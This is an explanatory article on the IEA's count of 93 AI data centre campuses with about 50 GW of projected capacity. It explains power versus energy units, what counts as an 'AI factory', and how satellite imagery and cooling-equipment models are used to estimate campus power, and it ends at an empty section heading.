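# The IEA's count of 93 AI factories and the comparison of their 50 GW with Great Britain's peak demand

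## What the IEA reported and the units it used

On 19 November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that it was tracking 93 "AI factories", its name for large, advanced data centres that companies build specifically to train and run AI models. Their combined projected capacity is about 50 gigawatts (GW), roughly equal to Great Britain's annual peak electricity demand.

These figures come from press coverage of the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reported the count on the technology site Tom's Hardware the same day, under a headline that ends "93 large 'AI factories' with projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts". Five days later Udinmwen (2026), in *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, repeated both numbers on the site TechRadar, but wrote that the 93 facilities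 "could consume 50GW of electricity". The comparison with peak demand comes from a subheading in 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, which equates fewer than 100 projects with Britain's peak demand.

The two English versions refer to different quantities, projected capacity and consumption. Projected capacity is the power a campus should be able to draw once its developers have finished every planned phase. Consumption is the power it actually draws, which may be much less, or even zero if the campus is still under construction.

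### The agency and its Outlook

The IEA is an intergovernmental body in Paris that Western governments set up in 1974, after the first oil shock, to work on oil supply. It now covers the whole energy system, including coal, gas, renewables, electricity markets and efficiency, on behalf of 32 member countries (Britain and the United States among them) and 13 association countries, which include China and India. As well as publishing statistics, it advocates policies for reliable, affordable and sustainable energy. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA special report of April 2026, carries the usual disclaimer in its front matter that it reflects the views of the agency's secretariat and not necessarily those of each member country.

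The *World Energy Outlook* is the agency's flagship report. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, ranks it among the most influential annual studies of where energy use, investment and emissions are heading. The 2026 edition came out during the final stages of the COP31 climate talks in Antalya, and much of it concerns the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and its effects on oil and gas markets. Data centres are also prominent. 金融界 treats them as one of the Outlook's two main themes, alongside growing global demand for air conditioning, and reports the IEA's warning that surging data centre investment is pushing power grids close to their limits.

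The Outlook presents several scenarios rather than a single forecast, each showing what would follow from a given set of assumptions about government policy. The relevant one here is the Stated Policies Scenario, which has its own chapter, the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026). As Evans explains, it includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will keep pledges that lack firm policy behind them. For example, it would probably count a government's published, detailed rules for connecting large users to the grid if they had a budget and a timetable but still awaited a vote in parliament. The stricter Current Policies Scenario would exclude those rules because it includes only policies already legislated or in force. Neither scenario would count a minister's bare promise of cheaper power by 2035. The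 third main scenario, Net Zero Emissions by 2050, starts from a limit of 1.5C of warming in 2100 and works backwards to what the energy system would have to do.

A number from the Stated Policies Scenario is a projection of what would happen if governments did roughly what they have already set in motion and the modellers' other assumptions about technology, prices and growth held.

### Power and energy

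Gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which something uses electricity, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the amount it uses over a period. News reports often use the two interchangeably, but the 50 GW figure is hard to understand without distinguishing them.

A kettle that draws 3 kilowatts (kW) and takes three minutes to boil uses 3 kW × 0.05 hours, or 0.15 kilowatt-hours. A 10-watt LED lamp left on for fifteen hours uses the same amount of energy. Both add the same amount to the electricity bill, but the wiring has to carry 300 times as much power for the kettle as for the lamp.

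A national grid has the same problem on a larger scale. Its operator needs enough power stations and cables to supply the power drawn when the most kettles, heaters and trains are running at once. The amount of fuel the power stations burn over a year depends mainly on how much energy they produce.

A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, or about 333,000 of those kettles boiling at the same time. Fifty gigawatts is nearly 17 million of them. If something draws one gigawatt for an hour, it uses one gigawatt-hour, and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour. A year has 8,760 hours. One gigawatt that never pauses therefore uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year, or 8.76 TWh, which gives a simple rule:

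energy in a year (TWh) = average power (GW) × 8.76

The conversion applies to average power, whereas capacity is a maximum. Multiplying the 93 campuses' capacity of 50 GW by 8.76 therefore gives the most electricity they could use in a year (438 TWh), not an estimate of what they will use. Converting annual use to average power is safer. A sector that uses 1,000 TWh in a year draws about 114 GW on average.

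Reports on the Outlook contain two easily confused comparisons with Great Britain, one in gigawatts and one in terawatt-hours. The first compares the 50 GW of AI factories with the country's peak demand. The second concerns annual energy use. According to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on The Guardian, AI data centres will need an extra 350 TWh a year by 2030, which is more than Great Britain uses in a year. The phrase "an entire Great Britain" appears in the same line of Morales's headline as the 93 AI factories, so readers could take it as a description of them. It more probably refers to the 350 TWh, since it directly follows a statement about growth by 2030.

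The reports also differ on what the 350 TWh covers. *МЭА* (2026), in the Russian business daily Kommersant, applies the figure to all data centres. The Greek version fits the other published numbers better. If the whole sector roughly doubles to about 1,000 TWh, it adds about 500 TWh, and Skai.gr attributes three quarters of the extra demand to AI, or around 375 TWh. If all data centres added only 350 TWh, the sector would fall well short of doubling.

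*IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), mentions a prediction that 140 proposed data centre schemes in the UK could together require 50 GW, which it puts at 5 GW more than the country's current peak. This figure is unrelated to the 50 GW in the IEA's count of AI factories, although both are compared with British peak demand.

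### What a data centre does with electricity

A data centre is a building full of computers. Most of its electricity goes to the servers, which store data and carry out calculations, and much of the rest goes to cooling equipment, which is how *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) explains the high demand. The servers need cooling because practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and the chips would soon fail if that heat weren't removed. Some power is also lost before it reaches the chips, in the transformers and converters that lower the voltage to a level they can use.

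AI work concentrates this demand in a small space. Servers stand in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. The IEA calculated in its April report that by 2027 a single rack in an advanced data centre could have the peak power demand of 65 households, and the cooling system would have to remove as much heat from it as 30 domestic gas boilers produce. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the agency expected it to rise another fourfold by 2027. The load can also swing by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators are installing batteries.

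Those servers train AI models and run them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over a vast body of data until the model performs well, and it can occupy a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Running the model to answer a question or write software uses far less electricity each time but happens an enormous number of times. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same period. The IEA estimated that if every conventional internet search became a simple AI query, the total would be under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres already consume.

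That does not mean AI's demand for power is exaggerated, because the growth is in uses other than simple text queries. Generating video, reasoning at length and working through long tasks as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. But the energy needed for any given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Total consumption depends on which of these trends is stronger, and small changes in the assumptions about either can change a projection greatly.

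### The sector's total and the 93 campuses

Kitson reports that the IEA, in its 2026 Outlook, projects that all the world's data centres will use about 1,000 TWh a year by the end of the decade, roughly double today's level. Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) attributes that figure to the Stated Policies Scenario.

The November figure of roughly 1,000 TWh is only slightly higher than the IEA's earlier projections. The agency's first major study of the subject, in April 2025, had a central projection of 945 TWh for 2030, as Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* reports. A year later, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* put consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand at that date. The November figure is about 5% higher than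 that projection, though some of the increase may be rounding, since 1,000 is a round number.

The world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of it. Their consumption would have to grow by about 14% a year to rise from 485 to 950 TWh in five years. That is slightly slower than their 17% growth in 2025, when total electricity demand rose by 3%.

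The doubling applies to all data centres, including those that host websites, company records and video streaming. In April, the IEA projected a tripling between 2025 and 2030 for AI-focused data centres alone, a category in its electricity statistics that is wider than AI factories. Morales's headline applies the doubling to AI data centres, which probably understates their growth.

The 93 campuses are a different kind of evidence from the 1,000 TWh figure. The IEA tracks the campuses with satellite images, so anyone with the same images could in principle check them. The 1,000 TWh comes from a model that has to cover thousands of data centres nobody tracks by satellite and make assumptions about chips, efficiency, finance and grid connections several years ahead. The April report's acknowledgements credit two analysts with geospatial work and another with modelling data centre demand.

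By April 2026 the IEA's satellite tracking showed that the capacity of AI factories had more than tripled in 18 months. Over much of the same period, its projection for the whole sector in 2030 rose only from 945 to 950 TWh. These figures are consistent because the IEA had already assumed a great deal of construction in the earlier projection, and it found that growth in 2025 was as expected. The agency also judged that shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and memory chips made the more aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely, however many projects developers announced. It left more room for demand to exceed expectations after 2030.

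For the same reason, it would be a mistake to add the 50 GW to the 1,000 TWh, even if the units matched. The sector's total for 2030 already includes the electricity the 93 campuses use that year, along with the consumption of smaller and older data centres. The 50 GW may not all be built by 2030, since projected capacity refers to finished campuses and developers often build in phases. If the IEA's analysts found ten more sites, the list would grow to 103 but the projection might not change, whereas if they came to expect faster gains in chip efficiency, they would lower the projection without removing any campuses from the list.

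## What the IEA means by an AI factory

In the executive summary of its April report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA describes AI factories as "cutting-edge data centres specifically designed for AI". In the chapter on data centre design, it describes a new generation of sites optimised for AI and notes that companies had previously built very few data centres for that purpose. The report's annex of definitions has no entry for AI factories.

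This definition is based on what a site is designed to do, which can be training models, running them to answer users' requests, or both. It sets no minimum number of chips and requires no particular type of owner, and the IEA expects AI factories to differ in both technical specifications and business models. Including sites that only run models is important because running models already takes more energy than training them.

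"Cutting-edge" is harder to apply. If it were a strict condition, campuses would drop off the list as their chips aged, and one that opened in 2024 might not qualify by 2028. The IEA tracks construction towards a finished size, which suggests the word only describes the sites when they are new.

### Is there a minimum size?

A separate analysis in the April report covers 21 large AI data centres in the United States, with planned capacities from 600 megawatts (MW) to 5 GW, far more than a typical data centre that a company runs for itself or leases out. The IEA does not call these sites AI factories in that passage, but it refers readers to the chapter on AI factories for their hardware. It also reports that their capacity tripled in 18 months, and the executive summary gives the same figure for AI factories over the same period. The two groups are almost certainly the same, or nearly so.

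The smallest of the 21 sites has a capacity of 600 MW, but that can't be the threshold for the November list. Ninety-three campuses of at least 600 MW would total at least 55.8 GW, too much to describe as about 50. The average on the November list is about 540 MW, and if one campus is as large as 5 GW, the other 92 average about 490 MW. If the IEA measured capacity the same way both times, the November list must include sites smaller than any of the 21. The rise from 21 to 93 is therefore not a growth rate, because the later list has a wider scope.

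The Chinese-language financial news site 金融界 calls the 93 sites large, AI-only data centres and gives no minimum size. "AI-only" is slightly stricter than "designed for AI", since it could exclude a purpose-built AI campus that also does some ordinary computing. But "AI-only" is 金融界's paraphrase, so the IEA's own wording in April is the better guide.

### Nvidia's phrase

The phrase "AI factory" was in use well before the IEA adopted it. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, was already promoting it in March 2022, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced the company's Hopper chips by saying that data centres were becoming AI factories. The phrase suits Nvidia's business because the company sells the equipment for these factories. It compares a data centre to a manufacturing plant, with data and electricity as the raw materials and intelligence as the product, or more literally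 the text, images and decisions that models produce.

The IEA writes "so-called" before the phrase and puts it in quotation marks, which suggests that it was borrowing an industry term. It credits Nvidia as the source for its chart of rack power and load swings, and lists an Nvidia employee among the report's many outside reviewers. But the IEA applies the term only to sites that developers built for AI, whereas Nvidia's slogan was about what data centres in general were turning into.

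### How the sites differ physically

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. A large model needs more computing power and memory than one chip can provide, so engineers connect dozens of chips to work as a single computer. The chips constantly exchange results, so engineers place them close together to reduce delays and electrical losses, which has rapidly increased the power demand of each rack.

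The IEA traces the increase through successive Nvidia designs. In 2020, an Ampere rack held 32 chips rated at about 400 watts each and drew around 13 kW. A Blackwell rack, the current design when the report came out, holds 72 chips of 1,000 watts each and draws 130 kW. Nvidia had also announced a Rubin rack that would draw 600 kW. These steps roughly match the elevenfold and fourfold rises in the IEA's summary, since 13 kW × 11 × 4 is 572 kW.

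However, the starting figure of 13 kW for a 2020 rack looks too low. Thirty-two chips at 400 watts each need 12.8 kW, which leaves only 0.2 kW for the ordinary processors, networking and storage that the figure is supposed to include. In a Blackwell rack, everything other than the AI chips takes about 58 kW. If the 2020 rack drew more than 13 kW, power density rose less than elevenfold, though still very quickly.

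At these densities air can no longer carry the heat away fast enough, so operators increasingly pump liquid through the racks. Liquids absorb far more heat than the same volume of air. According to the IEA, a single rack can also weigh more than a pick-up truck, which is a problem in buildings with floors designed for lighter equipment.

Delivering the power is also difficult, because at the usual 400 volts the equipment that supplies electricity to the densest racks would take up as much room as the computers. Designers are therefore moving to 800 volts. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power. Because losses in a cable rise with the square of the current, a copper cable with a quarter of the cross-sectional area then loses no more power than before. Many designers also plan to distribute direct current, which chips use, instead of the grid's alternating current,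 to avoid some of the conversions along the way.

The rapid swings in demand occur because the GPUs in an AI cluster work in step. They all calculate intensively, then all pause to exchange data, so their power use rises and falls together. In a conventional data centre, thousands of servers do unrelated jobs, and their peaks and troughs largely cancel out. The swings in an AI cluster can reach tens of megawatts, enough to damage equipment or disturb the voltage on the local grid. Operators can smooth the load with software, but that tends to waste electricity. Otherwise they need capacitors to absorb changes lasting thousandths of a second and batteries for longer ones.

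The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times the cost per kilowatt of a nuclear power plant. At that price, an average campus on the November list would cost between $21 billion and $27 billion. If all its power went to computing, the campus could hold around 4,100 Blackwell racks, or about 300,000 AI chips. Cooling and electrical losses would lower that number.

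These features are typical of AI factories, but a site doesn't need all of them to be one. For example, the IEA expects some AI-optimised sites to keep using 400-volt alternating current, so older electrical equipment doesn't rule out counting a hall that its developer built for AI.

### Neighbouring categories

Several other terms cover some of the same sites, and two of them have nearly the same name. Each uses a different criterion.

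| Term | What puts a site in the category |
|---|---|
| AI factory (IEA) | Its developers designed it for AI |
| AI-focused data centre (IEA) | It has large numbers of servers with specialised AI chips |
| Hyperscale data centre (IEA) | A major technology company runs it on a massive scale |
| Colocation or service provider data centre (IEA) | Its operator leases space to customers, or provides both space and computers |
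| Gigafactory (IEA) | Its power demand is on the scale of a gigawatt |
| AI factory (European Union) | The EU's supercomputing programme selected it for support |
| AI gigafactory (European Union) | It belongs to a planned group of much larger, publicly supported sites |

A single campus can fit several of these descriptions. If Microsoft builds one to train models, it is an AI factory, an AI-focused data centre and a hyperscale data centre. If a property developer builds the same campus and leases it to an AI company, it is a colocation site instead of a hyperscale one, but still an AI factory. The IEA calls the 21 American sites "AI-focused hyperscale data centres" in a chart title. Adding a count of AI factories to a count of hyperscale sites would therefore count many campuses twice.

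AI-focused data centres are the easiest to confuse with AI factories, partly because press descriptions of the two sound alike. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes AI-focused data centres as facilities designed for much higher loads than traditional ones, which would also describe AI factories. The IEA classifies a data centre as AI-focused by the equipment inside, so an older cloud data centre whose owner fills several halls with GPUs could become AI-focused even if it wasn't designed for AI.

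AI-focused data centres are a wider category than AI factories. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use around 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW. The 93 campuses could use at most 438 TWh, even if all of them were finished by then, so other sites would have to account for the rest.

In the European Union, an AI factory is a supercomputer optimised for AI, together with services that help start-ups, small companies and researchers use it. Public money pays for much of it. The planned gigafactories would each have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as the biggest existing EU factory. In Blackwell racks, those chips would draw about 180 MW before cooling, a third of the average for the 93 campuses on the IEA's list. An EU gigafactory of that size would be far smaller than what the IEA calls a gigafactory, which is a data centre on the scale of a gigawatt.

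But public support doesn't disqualify a site from the IEA's category. An EU gigafactory would meet the April definition because it would be a large data centre built for AI, though it might be too small if the agency applies a minimum size.

The IEA reports that China had registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs each by early 2026. In Blackwell racks, 10,000 GPUs would need only 18 MW, about a thirtieth of the power of the average campus on the November list, so China's 42 and the IEA's 93 are not comparable.

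### Hard cases

The IEA's April report has no explicit rule for borderline sites, but its definitions and methods favour some readings over others. Disagreements over whether a site is an AI factory affect both the count of 93 and the 50 GW, while those over where one site ends and another begins usually affect only the count.

The IEA distinguishes AI-optimised sites from "hybrid approaches" that combine AI equipment with traditional computing. This suggests that a 1 GW campus with four 250 MW halls, three for ordinary cloud services and one for AI, is not an AI factory as a whole, though the AI hall could arguably be counted alone as a 250 MW site. If the IEA counted every campus with some AI capacity, the number would be well above 93, because the big technology companies increasingly use their cloud sites for AI. The total would also rise above 50 GW, but part of the increase would be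 power for non-AI uses such as websites and company records.

A campus can be an AI factory even if its owner sells cloud services. Companies that the IEA calls "neo-clouds" rent out AI chips over the internet, and the sites they build to do this are designed for AI, whoever the customers are. If the IEA's list includes any of these sites, excluding them would bring the count below 93.

A converted cryptocurrency mine is harder to classify. Bitcoin mining chips are useless for AI, so the new operator has to replace all the computers and mainly gains land, buildings and a grid connection. If it puts GPUs into the old sheds with few other changes, the site becomes an AI-focused data centre, but one that wasn't designed for AI. If it demolishes the sheds and builds new halls with liquid cooling, the site becomes an AI factory.

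The IEA's discussion of efficiency supports this distinction. The IEA notes that developers settle the cooling system, including whether a building can use liquid cooling, at the design stage, and that later changes are difficult or costly. Excluding every former mine would remove any rebuilt ones from the 93, while including every mine with GPUs would add sites, though many might be too small to change the 50 GW much.

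Two adjoining campuses with different owners should probably count as two, because the IEA treats data centres as separate facilities even when it groups them into a "cluster". Its April analysis defines a cluster as a group of data centres with at least 500 MW of designed capacity within a radius of 100 km. The average campus on the November list meets that threshold alone. Merging two neighbours would reduce the count from 93 to 92 and leave the 50 GW unchanged.

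If the IEA set a minimum size, merging sites could have the opposite effect. Suppose the minimum were 400 MW and two 300 MW campuses stood on either side of a road. Neither would be listed on its own, but counted as one site they would add one campus and 600 MW.

Ownership can also be hard to establish. One company may own the land, another the buildings and a third the chips, while a fourth runs its models on them. The count would then depend on whether a campus is split by owner of the land or of the chips. Since the IEA allows AI factories to have different business models, it makes more sense to treat a campus that one developer planned as a single site, however many tenants it has. Counting each tenant separately would raise the total above 93 without adding any power.

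The April report gives the clearest guidance on sites that developers build in phases. The IEA listed each of the 21 American sites at its full planned capacity, compared its electricity use "once complete" with that of households, and tracked construction separately. At least one site was planned at 5 GW and none below 600 MW, so their planned capacity totalled at least 17 GW, while the finished parts totalled little more than 6 GW. The agency evidently included campuses that were far from complete and counted each of them once.

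Under the reading that best fits the April report, the IEA already counts a campus with one finished building and seven more planned as one of the 93, and includes all eight buildings in the 50 GW. If it counted each phase separately and every campus had four, the list would have 372 entries averaging about 134 MW, with the same total. If it counted only finished campuses, the count and the total capacity would both be lower, probably by a great deal.

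## How satellite images are used to find and count the campuses

A satellite image shows how much of a campus exists on the day it is taken, but not what the developer intends to add, so anyone who counts AI factories has to combine images with permits, announcements or other records. The IEA described its tracking only briefly in April 2026, and it may have changed the method before it published the list of 93 in November. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tracks many of the largest sites with similar images and explains its reasoning in much more detail, which helps show how analysts make such estimates and how wrong the estimates can be.

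### The IEA's method in April 2026

In its April report, the IEA analysed 21 large AI data centres in the United States to find out whether companies were building these sites further from cities, and how quickly. It found that 19 were within 65 km of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. The sample suited those questions, but the agency didn't present it as a complete list of AI factories.

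Big technology companies had announced these projects, so the IEA's analysts probably started from the announcements and then looked for the sites in satellite images. For a wider study of data centre clusters in the same chapter, the IEA took planned projects from commercial databases and kept only those that had reached a credible stage. It may have compiled its list of AI sites the same way. It is unclear whether its analysts also searched images for unannounced campuses.

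After locating a site, analysts measured its finished floor space and estimated the installed capacity from that. The note to the IEA's chart doesn't give the number of megawatts per square metre. But the IEA reports that floor space and estimated capacity both tripled over the same period, so the average capacity per square metre must have stayed roughly constant, and the IEA's curve of installed capacity in effect shows the growth in floor space.

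An analyst could use a simple method to estimate installed capacity, spreading a campus's planned capacity evenly over its planned buildings. If a developer plans 1 GW in eight equal buildings and a January image shows three finished, the estimate is 375 MW. If a fourth is finished by April, the estimate rises to 500 MW. The IEA may have used another rule, such as a standard capacity per square metre for every site.

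Either rule would treat a finished building as a working data centre even if it still lacks transformers, chips or a grid connection, so the estimate probably exceeds the power that the campuses could draw. A standard figure per square metre could also make the estimate too low, because the newest halls fit much more power into the same space.

The IEA published construction stages for the power plants that developers are building at data centres, sorting them into pre-construction, site preparation, visible buildings and completed. The same stages would work for the campuses, but for the 21 sites the IEA reported only finished floor space and the capacity it estimated from that. Its description of the analysis doesn't mention cooling equipment or substations, which are central to Epoch AI's method.

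Images of finished buildings can't show the planned capacities of the 21 sites, so those figures must come largely from developers' plans. The 50 GW in Morales's headline is also a projected capacity, so it probably does too. If so, the satellite images contribute to the November total mainly by confirming that the sites exist and showing how far construction has progressed.

### The tripling in 18 months

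The IEA reported that installed capacity at the 21 sites tripled to more than 6 GW. The text doesn't give the starting capacity, but the tripling implies about 2 GW. The chart runs to January 2026, so the starting point was probably around the middle of 2024.

If capacity grew at a steady rate, the time it took to double follows from the tripling:

doubling time = 18 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 18 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099 ≈ 11.4 months

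That is growth of about 108% a year. The actual growth was less steady, because operators add capacity one building at a time. Adding a 1 GW campus to a base of 6 GW would raise the total by a sixth.

This rate isn't representative of AI data centres as a whole, because the IEA selected large sites that were under construction, and such sites are almost bound to grow quickly from a low base. The sample leaves out AI data centres that were finished earlier and have stopped growing, which would lower the average. According to the IEA, the electricity use of all AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, less than half the annual rate for the 21 sites. Part of that gap could also come from a delay between finishing a building and filling it with working computers.

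The tripling is still good evidence that construction was real and fast, because unlike an announced gigawatt, several hundred thousand square metres of roof can't be faked.

### How Epoch AI finds a campus

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news stories, other databases, social media and its own earlier research. For example, its researchers first learned of a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land and zoomed in on the buildings. The design matched that of an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

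The researchers find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Microsoft and to Amazon's cloud division.

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI relies on the equipment outside. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that their cooling units usually stand around the building or on its roof, where they appear as rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, stand in a row along the side. A substation should also be nearby to connect the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, but in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables showing. A factory might have one or two of these features, so Epoch AI identifies a data centre by the combination.

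The researchers use free, frequent images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 to work out when land was cleared and roofs went up. These images are too coarse to show individual fans, so to identify and count cooling equipment, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They can also pay for a satellite to take a new picture of a particular site.

Permits fill some of the gaps. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre in the United States normally needs an air quality permit to install them. The application gives the number of generators and the power of each. If a permit lists 100 generators of 2.5 MW, the site has 250 MW of backup power. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, so 250 MW would be a reasonable first guess at the site's capacity. But Epoch AI warns that backup power at the largest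 AI data centres is increasingly well below the peak, so its researchers check the figure against other evidence.

Epoch AI also needs a rule for where one site ends. It counts buildings as a single data centre if they are near each other, have the same hardware owner or facility operator, and run specialised AI hardware. It sets no fixed limit on distance, but the buildings are usually less than 10 km apart. Epoch AI could therefore count two halls that one company runs 8 km apart as one data centre, while someone who counts each plot of land would count two, although the total power would be the same.

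Other organisations also monitor data centres from space, although the IEA calls its tracking "unique". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis uses satellite images but sells its model to companies instead of publishing it. The federation adds that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Outsiders can repeat Epoch AI's arithmetic fairly easily, but they need practice to recognise a cooling tower from above.

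### From cooling towers to megawatts

The cooling equipment has to carry away the heat from the computers, so its size is a guide to how much power they can draw.

Epoch AI gives the example of a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. A close-up image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. To estimate how much heat a cooling unit can remove, the group built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses features such as the number and diameter of a unit's fans. It gives a total of 210.5 MW for the seven Omaha towers, or about 30 MW each.

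Two formulas turn this into electrical power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, and peak PUE is that ratio when both are at their maximum. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling towers also have to remove. It must be more than 1 but less than the peak PUE.

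For the Omaha building, the overhead is therefore between 1 and 1.2, which puts the IT power between 175 and 210 MW. At an overhead of 1.1, the calculation is:

IT power = 7 × 30.07 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW

total facility power = 191 MW × 1.2 ≈ 230 MW

A permit provides an independent check on the first step. It lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons a minute, so the permit implies about 212 MW of cooling. The estimate from the image differs by less than 1%.

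That match is better than the method usually achieves. Epoch AI calculates that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though it hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same data, so it would probably be somewhat less accurate at a new site.

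More cautiously, the group estimates that the IT power it calculates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the Omaha building, that gives a range of about 137 to 268 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value lies outside it. The permit is a reason to expect a smaller error here, though it confirms only the size of the cooling system, not the load on it.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power. Epoch AI based the estimate on satellite images, the cooling model, regulatory filings and information about chips.

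For some sites, the researchers have several power estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, they found six, based partly on direct reports of power capacity and partly on their cooling and chip models. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and the researchers judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The highest is 37% above the lowest, even though Abilene is one of the best documented AI sites in the world.

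Errors of this size matter less in a total than at a single site. Suppose an analyst estimated the power of 93 finished campuses of equal size this way, and each estimate had an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would usually be within about 4% of the truth. The margin would be wider if a few giant campuses made up much of the total. But an error shared by every site would not cancel out. If the model overstated cooling capacity by 10% at every site, the total would be 10% too high, however many campuses it covered.

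The errors also cancel out only where enough has been built to measure. The capacity figure for a mostly unbuilt campus comes from the developer's plans, which developers are more likely to overstate than understate.

### What the images leave open

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, so Epoch AI usually infers them from data on which companies own which chips, assuming that chips go into use about three months after their sale. The type of chip affects estimates of computing capacity more than estimates of power. Epoch AI expects the IT power in Omaha to rise by two thirds between September 2026 and the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 MW. Over the same period, it expects the site's computing capacity to grow about four and a half times, from the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 904,000, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Gigawatts are therefore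 a poor measure of how much AI computing the campuses can do.

Images also reveal little about how hard the chips are working. The cooling equipment shows how much heat a building could give off, and a hall with a quarter of its racks installed can look the same as a full one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is operating, but these can't measure its power use as a meter would.

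Projected capacity is harder to estimate for later phases. Cleared land suggests a developer means to build, but until foundations appear it gives only a rough idea of how many buildings will follow. Permits help, but developers change their plans and many local governments don't publish them. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, work on the second phase paused in January 2025. Satellite images can show a pause like that, but not why it happened or when work will resume.

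Even short-term schedules can be unreliable. *AI data centers near you*, an AIAIAI.FYI map that republishes Epoch AI's figures for 96 sites, lists Stargate Abilene at 824 MW, with 1,154 MW planned by 1 November 2026. The map is dated 18 November, so either construction was behind schedule or the 824 MW estimate was out of date.

To limit this problem, Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of being finished. As a result, most of its projections reach only two or three years ahead. The IEA listed its 21 sites at their full planned capacity, so the two figures could be very different for a campus that will take more than three years to build.

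Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors than those in the cooling model itself. When Epoch AI's researchers first analysed the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers like those in Omaha, and the model gave 1.5 GW. They realised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error of 50% would have been much harder to notice. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. AIAIAI.FYI now shows the entire site at 369 MW, about a quarter of the original result.

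Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside to measure, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so the group has to rely on other evidence. It expects the design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

An analyst can also miss a site. Epoch AI thinks this is most likely for data centres below 100 MW, which attract less attention but could add up to a lot of computing. Missing them would matter less for the IEA's list, where the average campus is more than five times that size. A large campus is harder to miss, but it could still go unnoticed in a country where the authorities publish few permits and the local press doesn't cover construction.

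As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the group has found. Much of the missing capacity may be in older or smaller data centres that the IEA wouldn't call AI factories, so the estimate doesn't imply that half of the large campuses are missing. This range is still much wider than the margin of error on a typical site, and sharper images of the known campuses would do little to narrow it.

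## Which campuses are in the count

Morales's headline gives two figures, 93 campuses and about 50 GW, but doesn't name any sites, and neither do the IEA's earlier publications. In April the IEA analysed 21 large AI data centres, most or all of which are probably on the November list, but it didn't name the sites or their owners. Its chart shows each site's installed capacity and distance from a city, without labels. An IEA presentation at the Asia Clean Energy Forum in June repeated the analysis, also without names. Unless the IEA names a campus, the most anyone can say is that it is probably on the list.

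The April analysis describes some of the larger campuses, the 21 American sites, which had planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW. The IEA expected each to use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households once complete. All were still under construction, and the agency didn't list which were already partly operating.

### The average and the typical campus

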